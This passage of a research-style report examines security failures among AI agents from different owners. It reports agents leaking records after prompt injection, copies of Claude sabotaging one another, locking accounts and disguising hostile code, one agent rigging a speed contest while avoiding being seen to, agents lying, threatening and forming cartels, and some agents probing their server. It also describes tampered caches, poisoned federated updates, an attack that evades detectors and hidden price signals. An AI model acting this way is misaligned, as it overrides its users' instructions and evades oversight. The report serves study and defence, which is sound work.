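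The access rule worked as intended, since an authorised person had asked a question. It controlled who could open the records but not where the contents went afterwards. The colleague might not notice anything wrong, because the systems still answered 62% to 95% of ordinary questions correctly with the hostile text in place, depending on the model and the database.

GPT-4.1 mini leaked the records about once in every four to nine questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them in the main setup, but sometimes did in a variant where the attacker wanted the data copied into the public table instead of emailed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini searched the database, the records leaked about once in every six to sixteen questions, because the weaker model had reworded the hostile instruction in a way that hid its intent. Naik and colleagues used one organisation's system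 throughout, but the same could happen whenever a careful agent relies on another company's summary.

### How a false revenue figure loses its history

Rewording can hide a false fact as well as a hostile instruction. Ko and colleagues imagine a compromised agent at one firm that alters a revenue forecast, and a trading agent at another firm that acts on it. With some numbers added, the chain might look like this:

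1. Firm A's finance agent reads a spreadsheet that forecasts revenue of £41 million and carries the label "unaudited draft". The agent is compromised and reports £47 million, citing the spreadsheet.
2. Firm A's reporting agent summarises several reports for clients. It writes: "Revenue should reach £47 million this quarter."
3. Firm B's trading agent reads the summary along with the news and recent prices, and buys shares.

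The figure becomes false at step 1, but until step 2 anyone could have opened the spreadsheet and found £41 million. The record of the figure's origin disappears at step 2 because the summary doesn't mention the spreadsheet or the draft, which leaves Firm B with no source to check.

When the trade loses money, Firm B's log contains a genuine message from Firm A with the figure £47 million, but nothing about how Firm A arrived at it. Firm A's log may contain the spreadsheet, but Firm A doesn't know about the trade and has no reason to check it. If the compromised agent writes its own log entries, it may also record £47 million as the spreadsheet's figure.

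Pooling the logs would help more than Ko and colleagues suggest. An investigator with both logs could compare the original spreadsheet with the summary, if Firm A had kept it. Showing that the figure caused the trade would be harder, because a language model mixes its inputs and keeps no record of which one led to which decision. Ko and colleagues note that existing methods for tracing such influence give only partial answers even within a single model. Firm B could rerun its agent with the figure set to £41 million and see whether it still bought the shares. This would require the same model version, the same news and several attempts, because the agent might decide differently each time.

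Nobody has documented a trade like this, but researchers have measured the loss at step 2. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examined messages in which someone claimed to have authorisation for an action, with a note that nobody had verified the claim. Ordinary summarisers lost the meaning of the note in 10% to 13% of cases. Programs that compress an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. These programs ran on small open models, so the upper end of that range may not apply to larger ones. The claim survived without the note's meaning, so the next agent read it as fact, even though no attacker was involved. In a separate test in the same paper, weakening the note changed a monitoring model's decisions.

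Even a low rate of loss adds up over a long chain. If five agents in a row each have a 12% chance of dropping the note, and nobody restores it, it will be lost in $1 - 0.88^5 \approx 47\%$ of cases. The false release fee in the valve order became credible in the same way.

One remedy is to pass on each claim with a separate record of its source. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tried this in chains of five stages, using a record of each claim's source, evidence, level of support and history. Agents made fewer unsupported additions than when they passed on text alone, but the record doesn't verify the claim. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) builds summaries from claims already tied to passages in the source documents, and reports that this preserves the attribution without making the summaries more accurate.

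With such a record, Firm B could at least ask to see the spreadsheet. But Firm A's compromised agent could write "£47 million, audited" in the record as well as in its report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, treats reliably tracing individual claims through long chains of paraphrase, memory and messages as an unsolved problem.

Tracing is harder still when agents exchange information that people can't read. Some experimental systems send the numbers a model computes while reading, known as its KV cache, because these carry more detail than a short message. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) split the evidence for each of 65 questions among different agents. A coordinator answered 34% of the questions exactly right when it received the agents' KV caches and 23% when it received only text. An attacker who knew the model's inner workings could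 alter the caches so that exact answers fell from 32% to 8%, and a check on the size of the numbers didn't detect the change. Each agent also sent a short readable statement, but checking these wouldn't have helped, because they could stay the same.

Brito and Baquero then added a checksum that depends on a secret key. It accepted all 774 unaltered packages and rejected all 295 that had been changed in transit. Like the signature on an Agent Card, it protects against tampering in transit but not against a sender that signs false content, as Firm A's finance agent would.

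### A prescription that no service has seen

Companies could reduce leaks by encrypting the data so that even the agents processing it can't read it. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Ko and colleagues use a medical example to show what can go wrong:

1. Alice uploads encrypted scans. Agents from several vendors analyse them, make a diagnosis and write a prescription, all in encrypted form.
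2. Alice, who has the only key, decrypts the prescription. Suppose it says 5 mg.
3. She changes it to 50 mg and sends it to an online pharmacy, claiming that the service wrote it.

A clinic would normally sign its prescriptions, but these vendors can't sign text they have never seen. They could sign the encrypted version, but the pharmacist can't read it. Because the text is kept secret to protect Alice, nobody can contradict her.

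One partial solution is for Alice to send the pharmacy the signed encrypted prescription with a mathematical proof that it decrypts to 5 mg, without revealing her key. The pharmacy would then reject 50 mg. Some electronic voting systems use such proofs to show that officials decrypted the votes correctly. However, the vendors would still be signing a result they had never read, so a faulty or sabotaged prescription would also get a valid signature. The example therefore shows that a particular design lacks a check, not that confidentiality and integrity must always conflict.

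### What a proof can show, and what it costs

A service could supply a proof of inference to show that the vendors ran the right model. The vendor first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, and the proof then shows that the model with that fingerprint produced a given output from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing protected information, such as the model's weights. Neither kind of proof shows that the output is medically correct.

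Ko and colleagues call these methods impractical because of their extreme overheads, which was a fair description in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per output token from LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model, and repeats an estimate that another, zkLLM, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

The cost has since fallen sharply. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B. For 1,000 tokens and 32 billion parameters, the lower figure gives

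$$32 \times 10^9 \times 1000 \times 0.48 \times 10^{-12} \approx 15 \text{ seconds},$$

and the higher one gives 24 seconds. That is 40 to 64 times cheaper than zkLLM by the same measure, though part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor. *Sable*'s proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Another recent system, FlashProve, includes zero knowledge and costs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token, on a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

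The 18-day estimate was probably too high even for zkLLM. It counts 803 seconds, the time to prove one pass through the model, for every token. *Sable*'s comparison implies that one pass covers about 2,000 tokens. If a vendor waits until the answer is complete and proves all the tokens together, the proving time per token is far lower.

A pharmacy could wait 20 seconds for a prescription, but the same delay would be more of a burden for agents that exchange dozens of messages. Faster methods exist, but they can reveal some of what encryption was meant to protect. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one whose proofs take about 0.012 seconds to check, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, but each proof contains some of the model's weights and intermediate values. *NanoZK* (2026) aims to keep these private and produces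 proofs of under 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer, though its measurements cover much smaller networks than current models use.

None of these figures covers Alice's case. A zero-knowledge proof hides data from whoever checks it, but the vendor that runs the model can still see the input. If the scans must also stay secret from the vendors, the vendors would have to prove a calculation on encrypted data, which the figures don't include.

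A secure chip instead decrypts the scans only inside an isolated area that the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. The chip signs a statement of which software it loaded there, and that software can sign the prescription before it leaves, so the pharmacy could detect the change to 50 mg. But Alice and the pharmacy have to trust the chip's maker and the isolation, and with several vendors the pharmacy needs a valid statement for every step. Ko and colleagues suggest combining secure hardware with lightweight proofs. They consider current protocols too slow for real-time use but give no measurements.

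Both methods show that a known program processed the data it received. Neither would have detected the false revenue forecast, because Firm A's reporting agent did produce its summary from a report that contained the £47 million figure.

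## What happens when agents have incompatible goals or learn from one another?

Agents with different owners can pursue conflicting goals on a shared task even if nobody has broken into any of them. A signature can show who sent a recommendation, and a proof can show which model produced it, but neither shows whose interests the recommendation serves. Agents can also change one another's behaviour by sharing training updates or by talking.

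Ko and colleagues illustrate conflicting incentives with an example in which a hospital's diagnostic agent works with a drug company's treatment agent. Both should help the patient, but the company's agent also has a reason to sell its owner's drugs. In the example, the company's agent poses as a senior medical director or a compliance bot, invents clinical guidelines, and gets the hospital's agent to prefer an expensive drug to an equally effective generic one.

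This example combines kinds of conduct that call for different checks. Suppose the company's drug costs £300 and the generic costs £20.

| What the company's agent does | What the hospital's agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Recommends the £300 drug and states that its owner makes it | Compare the prices |
| Lists only the trials in which the drug did well | Get the other trials from another source |
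| Cites a guideline that doesn't exist | Look up the guideline |
| Signs its message as the hospital's medical director | Verify the sender |

Even an honest recommendation involves a conflict, because the company wants to gain £280 at the hospital's expense, but any human sales representative has the same motive. A common authority that confirmed identities would stop only the impersonation. The invented guideline needn't be a deliberate lie, since language models sometimes make up sources, but it would still mislead the hospital's agent.

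### Taking turns with a shared plan

Incompatible goals can spoil a result without any deception. Suppose the two agents take turns editing a plan that sets the share of patients who get the £300 drug. The hospital's agent aims for 10% and the company's agent for 90%, and each moves the figure halfway towards its target. The figure ends up alternating between about 37% and 63%, so even right after its own edit, the hospital's agent is about 27 percentage points above its target.

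*Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) analyses alternating updates of this kind mathematically. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the two goals, so halving the distance cuts the error to a quarter. The paper recommends limiting how much an untrusted agent can overwrite. If the company's agent could move the figure only a tenth of the way to its target, the plan would swing between about 17% and 25%. The agents in this analysis, however, follow fixed rules and never try to stop each other from editing.

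### Three agents and one server

In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic tested how language-model agents act when their goals are incompatible. In each episode, researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to take the same Python program on a fourth machine and rewrite it in a different language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

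The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own work, using increasingly aggressive methods. Some locked the other agents' accounts or wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work. Some disguised hostile code as another agent's. No researcher had asked them to do this, and each agent was trying to finish an ordinary programming job.

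Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent cut off the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate.
- Truce: all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

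The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was, because it counts only how episodes ended. Agents running on Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. Greater capability seems to have improved how episodes ended without reliably preventing attacks. An agent that is better at managing a server can also seize it faster, and having that skill doesn't mean it knows when to stop. Anthropic suspects that the worst models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. It also points out that the independence that lets an agent work unsupervised can conflict with the judgement to stop and ask a person.

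A truce can also be a bad result for an owner. In several episodes, agents running on Mythos 5 agreed to test the speed of each version and keep the fastest. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions. If three companies had each owned one of the agents, two of them would have lost the program in a contest they never agreed to.

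However, one organisation ran all three agents on the same model, which may have helped them understand each other's positions or led them to escalate in the same way. Separate owners might each have told their agent not to give way. The agents also shared a machine and had enough control over it to lock each other out. The agents in the valve order have no such control over another firm's systems, so the experiment is most relevant to places that several owners' agents can alter, such as a shared code repository.

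Training agents to stand up to rivals may make them behave worse. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and training in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had left out both kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist other agents may hold their goals so firmly that people find them harder to correct.

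### A bad lesson in a shared update

The agents on Anthropic's server kept their original models throughout, but organisations can let their models learn from one another, often through federated learning. Each organisation trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into an update for everyone. This lets organisations keep their data private, but it also prevents them from checking the data the others used.

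Ko and colleagues describe how a fault could spread between two firms that moderate online posts:

1. Somebody mislabels part of Firm A's training data, so that disguised advertisements count as acceptable.
2. Firm A's model learns to let these advertisements through.
3. Firm B adds Firm A's update to its own model, which then also becomes less likely to flag them.
4. The firms keep exchanging updates, and over several cycles both models develop the same blind spot.

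An attacker does the mislabelling in their version, but a careless contractor could have the same effect.

Each firm monitors its model's loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Firm A's loss falls as usual, because the model is correctly learning the wrong labels. Firm B's labels are right, but disguised advertisements may be too rare to affect its average loss much. Suppose Firm B tests its model on 10,000 posts, of which 50 are disguised advertisements. The model starts by catching 90% of them, and each cycle cuts that rate by a tenth. After five cycles it catches only 53%, so it misses 23 advertisements instead of 5. If the same updates cut its mistakes on all other posts from 400 to 350, its total mistakes fall from 405 to 373, and Firm B would conclude that the updates are working.

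The scenario is invented, but there is now direct evidence that a few bad participants can spoil a shared model without an obvious fall in its usefulness. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, simulated federated training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with some participants training on harmful material:

| Malicious participants | Safety score (out of 100) | Usefulness score (out of 10) |
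|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 3.3 |

With a different set of ordinary training data, when 20% of participants were malicious, the safety score fell from 53.9 to 10.6, but the usefulness score fell only from 4.2 to 3.8. An organisation that tracked usefulness alone could have missed the problem. But the harmful data made the model unsafe in general, which a standard safety test would reveal. The experiment doesn't show that a narrow blind spot, such as one for disguised advertisements, would spread in the same way or grow with each cycle.

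Established methods for limiting the effect of unusual updates hardly helped. When 30% of participants were malicious, the safety score was 14.8 without protection and between 11 and 21 across the seven methods tested. A detector that Tao and colleagues trained on examples of good and bad updates raised the score back to between 66 and 77, depending on the version.

An attacker might evade such a detector. Many federated systems use LoRA, a training method that needs little computing power and changes a model through the product of two small tables of numbers. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants submit the two tables separately and nobody checks the product. If honest participants send pairs such as 10 and 1 or 1 and 10, a pair of 10 and 10 contains no unusual number, but its product is ten times too large. Dong and colleagues used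 this principle to build an attack that standard detectors missed. Tao and colleagues' detector might miss it too, because it reads only one of the two tables.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model might also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model trained on meaningless data from a biased "teacher" model could acquire the teacher's bias, an effect they called subliminal learning. If this happened reliably, a firm's model could acquire a flaw from another firm's model even if the first firm had read every line of the training data.

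Later work makes this look less likely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the LoRA settings and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on whether the model saw the same surrounding text in training and in use.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar bias could pass through conversation, without any training. They used six agents in a chain, running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first tried every three-digit number to see which ones made the model favour a particular animal. For example, a prompt to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite. They then gave the first agent such a prompt and had it spread this preference for the number down the chain. They discarded the few conversations that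 mentioned the animal.

After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named a lion about 20 times as often as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent did so about twice as often. By the end of the chain, the difference was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues picked some numbers to make the model answer factual questions more truthfully and others to make it answer less truthfully, then ran chains of three agents. Accuracy differed between the two kinds of number by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Accuracy without the numbers was 78.7%, and even the "truthful" numbers lowered it by at least 4 points, so talking about any number lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The preprint's subtitle referred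 to "viral misalignment", but the conference version of *Thought Virus* refers to "subliminal biases", which suits the results better.

Anderson considers such hidden associations much harder to filter than open persuasion, because the messages contain nothing suspicious. But the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so a chain of agents from different developers would probably break it.

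### Ideas that agents pass on openly

An agent can also adopt a goal because another agent argues for it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to spread them further, similar to the self-copying instructions described earlier. They assigned six agents to a coding project but prompted one to promote a cause instead. The prompts used in the experiments had been revised by a language model over many rounds to make them spread better. The researchers counted an agent as converted if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file.

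Concern for whales spread more widely among the agents than a belief that AI should dominate humans. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Some Gemini agents that adopted it dropped their coding task and discussed "purging" agents that hadn't joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials agents probed the server they were running on.

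Ideas also changed as they spread. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could persist only in their files. Many ideas kept spreading after their content had faded. One that began as support for American dominance turned into a concern for the agents' own Linux software.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission, even when the researchers tried to develop versions of the ideas that would get past it. Warned agents sometimes talked the other agent out of the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but none that was very successful. They describe the risk as real but currently limited. Anderson agrees that the risk is easy to mitigate for now, though he suggests the result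 may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread in practice.

### Whether the change lasts

An agent that temporarily goes along with a group poses a different problem from one that keeps its new goal. Yang and colleagues count a redirected goal as a security failure only if a study names the objective that needed protecting and shows that interaction pushed the agent beyond what its owner authorised. They found little direct evidence of lasting changes of this kind, as opposed to temporary changes in behaviour.

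Some of the influence between agents seems to depend on text that is still in their context. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that removing the parts of a conversation that were driving a group's bad behaviour cut violations from 93% to 6% in scripted conversations and from 98% to 9% in conversations that agents had written themselves. These figures cover only conversations that met the study's conditions, but they suggest that the agents had not changed in any deeper way. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) gives a similar account of Moltbook, where agents read other agents' posts but did not save them to memory. Their vocabulary converged because they were all reading the same posts, so the network appeared to learn even though each agent retained little.

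Poisoned training updates change a model's weights, but they don't require agents to interact while working. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues come closer to what Yang and colleagues are looking for, but each shows only part of it. The coding agents abandoned their assigned task only within one short run, while the agents that met in pairs carried ideas from one session to the next but had no assigned task to abandon.

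## How can these risks be tested before deployment?

Researchers can find out how interaction between agents contributes to a failure by rerunning the task without that interaction. Firms can make the same comparison before their agents handle real orders.

### One order under three conditions

Suppose the three firms in the valve order build a sandbox, an isolated copy of their systems that uses no real money. They run the order 500 times under each condition and count a run as harmful if an agent spends outside the buyer's limits or reveals a secret. The figures are invented.

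| Condition | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles the whole order | 20 | 4% |
| Three agents, messages blocked | 25 | 5% |
| Three agents, messages allowed | 110 | 22% |

When messages are blocked, ordinary software still passes the quantity, price and date between the agents, but no free text.

Allowing messages raises the rate by 17 percentage points. The margin of error with this many runs is about 4 points, so the messages almost certainly cause harm in this sandbox. The gap between 4% and 5% is too small to distinguish from chance, so there is no sign that dividing the work causes harm by itself.

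Interaction seems to amplify a failure that already existed, but the firms would have to read the runs to be sure. If the 25 harmful runs without messages all involve overspending, and most of the extra 85 involve leaked price lists, the messages have created a new failure.

A low harm rate can also mean that the agents got little done. Suppose they complete 95% of orders with messages and 40% without, and that harm occurs only in completed orders. If the harm rates per completed order are 23% and 12.5%, the gap is less than twofold, compared with more than fourfold across all orders.

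The test doesn't show which message caused the damage. Its result also doesn't mean that 22% of real orders will go wrong, because real attackers adapt and the supplier may change its model.

### What a real test of this kind found

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) ran such a test on teams of four agents, using invented office tasks such as payments and access requests. Two specialists and a coordinator produced a recommendation. The fourth agent, the executor, then chose whether to check the policy's conditions before acting, act straight away, or do nothing.

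Zhu saved the coordinator's message and reran only the executor's choice. The executor received the real message, no message, or a neutral one in the same format. The neutral message separates the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message. Software then replayed each choice in two versions of the task, one where the policy's condition held (for example, a manager had given approval) and one where it didn't.

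| What the executor received | Broke the policy when the condition didn't hold | Completed the task when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral message | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| No message | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Each figure comes from 960 runs on four models. Blocking the message prevented nearly all the violations but left 44% of legitimate tasks undone.

A follow-up with 959 saved messages suggests that the harm came from bad advice rather than communication itself. When the coordinator recommended acting straight away, the executor broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 after a neutral message. When the coordinator recommended checking first, the executor never broke the policy in 713 cases, compared with 39 violations after a neutral message. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on how often the coordinator gives bad advice. Claude Sonnet 5 never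 recommended acting straight away in 240 cases, and its messages caused no extra violations. But the same model wrote and read each message, so we can't tell whether Sonnet 5 would have resisted bad advice from another firm's agent.

The follow-up also shows how easy it is to exaggerate the benefit of blocking messages. Hiding the message removed 209 of the 218 original violations (96%), but it also produced 31 violations in cases that had been safe. The net reduction was 178 out of 959, or about 19 percentage points.

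In a separate set of 12 tasks, the executor needed the coordinator's message to learn how to make the required check. The real message raised safe completion from 15% to 89% and cut violations from 10% to zero. Zhu designed the tasks this way, so the result shows that the method can detect a helpful message, but not that such messages are common.

Comparisons with a single agent need equal budgets too, as Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities showed. Zhu fixes the budgets in advance and warns against matching the tokens that agents actually use, since receiving a message can change that number. A single agent with a matched budget broke the policy in 0.7% of runs and completed 93% of legitimate tasks. It also had more information than the executor and no coordinator to mislead it, so the result doesn't prove that teams are worse.

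Testing with a saved message makes the cause of a result clear but leaves out replies and rewording, which is how the £800 limit disappeared from the valve order. Letting agents run freely includes both but makes the cause harder to identify. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) acknowledges that its free-running tests changed both the route and the content of messages, so a result can't be attributed to either alone.

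Firms probably need both kinds of test. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents and their infrastructure in a sandbox, configured as they will be in deployment, and running them for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. For the valve order, each firm would have to supply a working copy of its agent, and the firms would have to repeat the test whenever anyone changed a model.

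### Why collusion needs a different comparison

Comparing a single agent with a group makes sense for risks such as overspending or leaking a secret, which an agent can do alone. For collusion, a single agent's rate is zero by definition, so a rise from 0% to 22% in a group would show only that collusion takes more than one agent. Yang and colleagues therefore call for comparisons that keep the group and vary the relation under study.

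Suppose a marketplace asks two agents to assess hauliers independently, and tests them on hauliers that both should reject. The marketplace varies whether the agents have a private channel and whether their owners would profit if the haulier were admitted. The table gives invented figures for how often both agents approve.

| | Neither owner profits | Both owners profit |
|---|---|---|
| No private channel | 10% | 20% |
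| Private channel | 14% | 35% |

Even honest agents approve 10% of the unfit hauliers, perhaps because they share a blind spot. Profit adds 10 points without a channel, since each agent may favour its owner unprompted. The channel adds 4 points when neither owner profits, which could be ordinary persuasion, and 15 points when both do. The 11-point difference between these two effects is the best evidence of collusion in the table. Counting every approval as collusion when both owners profit and the channel is open would give a much higher figure, 35%. Detecting an 11-point difference takes a large test, because its margin of error would be about 15 points with 100 hauliers per condition and about 5 with 1,000.

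Researchers can also compare groups with and without known colluders. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) assigned a random subset of agents to collude in some runs and gave them a private channel before the main discussion. Control runs used the same scenarios with no colluders. This design can test whether a monitor can spot collusion, but not whether agents would start colluding without being told to.

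*ORBIT* (2026), a testing framework, combines evidence from messages and rewards, much as Nakamura and colleagues did. It labels collusion "direct" if the agents used their private channel and gained an advantage, "attempted" if they only used the channel, and "hidden" if they gained an advantage without detectable coordination. The "hidden" label is reasonable in a test where researchers have told the agents to collude, but in a real market the same evidence could mean that the agents were lucky or skilled.

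### What 44 evaluations measured

Published evaluations often lack a necessary comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations. Of these, 42 test an attack or another failure, and 16 of those 42 also test a defence. The remaining two measure privacy without an attacker.

The audit identified 21 works on failures that a single agent could also have. Only six of them compare the group with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether the group made it worse. Another count covers 36 works on failures with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of those vary the relation that matters. (Some works are in both counts.)

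Most of the works also keep constant the conditions that would change when agents from different organisations work together. They keep the same members throughout, and their tests mostly begin after the agents have established whom to trust. Ten use deception games or negotiations, and many others use synthetic tasks with predefined roles.

Thirteen works calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different events. Suppose a hostile message is tested in 100 runs with five agents each. At least one agent obeys in 60 runs, 90 of the 500 agents obey in total, and money reaches the attacker in 12 runs. The success rate is 60% if a researcher counts runs in which any agent obeyed, 18% if they count individual agents, and 12% if they count thefts. Even within A2ASecBench, the success rates for spoofed cards and cloaked agents measure different things. Yang and colleagues want every rate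 to be reported with its unit and its definition of success.

Missing details make the works even harder to compare. Only 18 of the 44 report the exact number of agents, and 32 identify the models. Twenty use full records of what the agents did, but only one of those maps how the events depended on each other. A record may show that one agent read a hostile page and another later sent money, but not that the page caused the payment. To test that, researchers would have to replay the run without the page.

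### Three metrics for each challenge

Ko and colleagues propose three metrics for each challenge on their list:

| Challenge | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Unvetted grouping | Share of agents joining or leaving in a period; share passing identity, sandbox and behaviour checks; share of access updates made on time |
| Collusion | Score for unusual payoffs and hidden channels; score from format checks and hidden-message detectors; share of decisions made without other agents |
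| Conflicting goals | Individual rewards relative to the group's; share of detected conflicts resolved; share of agents reaching a baseline payoff |
| Self-tuning | Share of updates logged; delay before a monitor detects an anomaly; pass rate on a fixed test after each update |
| Provenance | Share of events with a full trace; share of messages authenticated; share of critical actions with a reconstructed cause |
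| Context bypass | Share of attack prompts blocked; share of harmless prompts blocked; agents affected per missed attack |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Share of messages encrypted and authenticated; share leaking sensitive data; share of illicit requests blocked |

To see how the grouping metrics work, suppose the valve order starts with three vetted agents. On Thursday a new haulier passes its checks, replaces the first carrier and creates an unvetted helper. One agent has left and two have joined, which makes three changes to a group of three, so turnover is 100%. Four of the five agents involved have passed the checks, so the pass rate is 80%. If helpers don't count as members, turnover falls to 67% and the pass rate rises to 100%. The change of carrier also requires three access updates within ten minutes. Two happen on time and one takes 40 minutes, so 67% of the updates meet the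 deadline.

The scores would be the same if the haulier behaved well during its checks and then turned hostile. The pass rate also does not measure how strict the checks are, and a marketplace could raise it by making them easier. If the rate covers applicants instead of members, a marketplace that rejects half of its applicants scores 50%, while one that admits everybody scores 100%.

For collusion, Ko and colleagues imagine a procurement agent that sends a secret signal by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. Another firm's inventory agent then overstates how much stock it needs, to the benefit of a third company. In the valve order, the three collusion metrics might look like this:

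- The supplier earns £1,600 on an order that usually brings £1,000, with a standard deviation of £200. That is three standard deviations above normal.
- A format check accepts both £48.0 and £48.00, so it finds nothing. A detector for hidden messages might notice the extra zero.
- The procurement agent consults another agent on 40 of 50 decisions, so its independence score is 20%.

An honest bulk order could produce the same figures, because the supplier earns more by selling more and the agents have to talk to agree a discount. But two suppliers could divide their customers by watching each other's prices, without exchanging a message, and still score 100% for independence. If they have done this for years, the historical baseline already includes their high profits.

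Testers also need to measure false alarms, which takes many honest cases. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means only four alarms in 3,894 honest episodes. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high where collusion is rare. If one order in 1,000 is collusive, a detector that catches 90% of collusive orders and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag about 11 honest orders for each collusive one it catches.

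The context-bypass metrics miss the salary leak that Ko and colleagues use to illustrate context bypass. They count blocked attack prompts, but each of the contractor's two questions is harmless on its own. The metrics also don't fit a single rule, such as the paper's example of halting the system when a score drops below 0.9, because a lower share of leaky messages is better and the delay before a monitor detects an anomaly is a length of time.

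Several of the metrics depend on records that their owners won't share. The buyer can count how many incoming messages have valid signatures, but it can't see the haulier's helpers or calculate the supplier's profit. Measuring the share of resolved conflicts requires records from an arbitration system, and these firms don't have one.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

A buyer may not be able to rely on the model developer's tests instead. Developers report many of these in a system card, a document published with a new model. In August 2026, Anderson argued that the tests in such cards hardly covered groups of agents. The two exceptions he named were Vending Bench Arena, the test with competing businesses, and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

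He overlooked at least two earlier capability tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes a multi-agent score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions. Anthropic later found that the agents had solved 11 questions in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the agents got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The system card for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, included a search test with Opus as the orchestrator, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025).

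These additions weaken Anderson's count more than his argument, because both tests measure how well a team finds information, and a team could do that perfectly while leaking private data or obeying a hostile member. Of the tests mentioned here, only Vending Bench Arena gives agents rival interests, and its agents did form cartels.

Some tests have names similar to those of multi-agent tests but don't involve groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on Vending-Bench, but in the basic version of that test one agent runs one business. The "multi-turn" safety tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 use longer conversations, not several agents.

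Anderson's count also predates the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a new test of groups.

Anthropic published its experiments on price-fixing and sabotage as separate research. A developer could run similar experiments on every new model before release to at least see whether copies of it tend to collude or fight. The manufacturer in the valve order would still need to test its procurement agent with the supplier's agent, because the developer doesn't know what instructions, tools and permissions the two firms have given their agents.

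## Which defences work when nobody controls the whole system?

A firm that finds a weakness through testing can repair its own agent but not its partners' agents, so its defences have to work from the parts of the system it can see and change. Yang and colleagues judge any defence by five questions. The table applies them to a simple filter used by the buyer in the valve order, which holds back any message that names a new bank account until an employee has read it.

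| Question | Answer for the buyer's filter |
|---|---|
| Which attack path does it block? | Messages that request payment to a new account, such as the false release fee |
| What can the defender see? | Messages that reach the buyer, but not what the supplier's agents tell each other |
| Where and when can the defender act? | At the buyer's boundary, before the payment agent reads the message |
| Whom must the defender trust? | The makers of the filter and the employee who reads the messages |
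| How can anyone undo the damage if it fails? | The filter offers no help |

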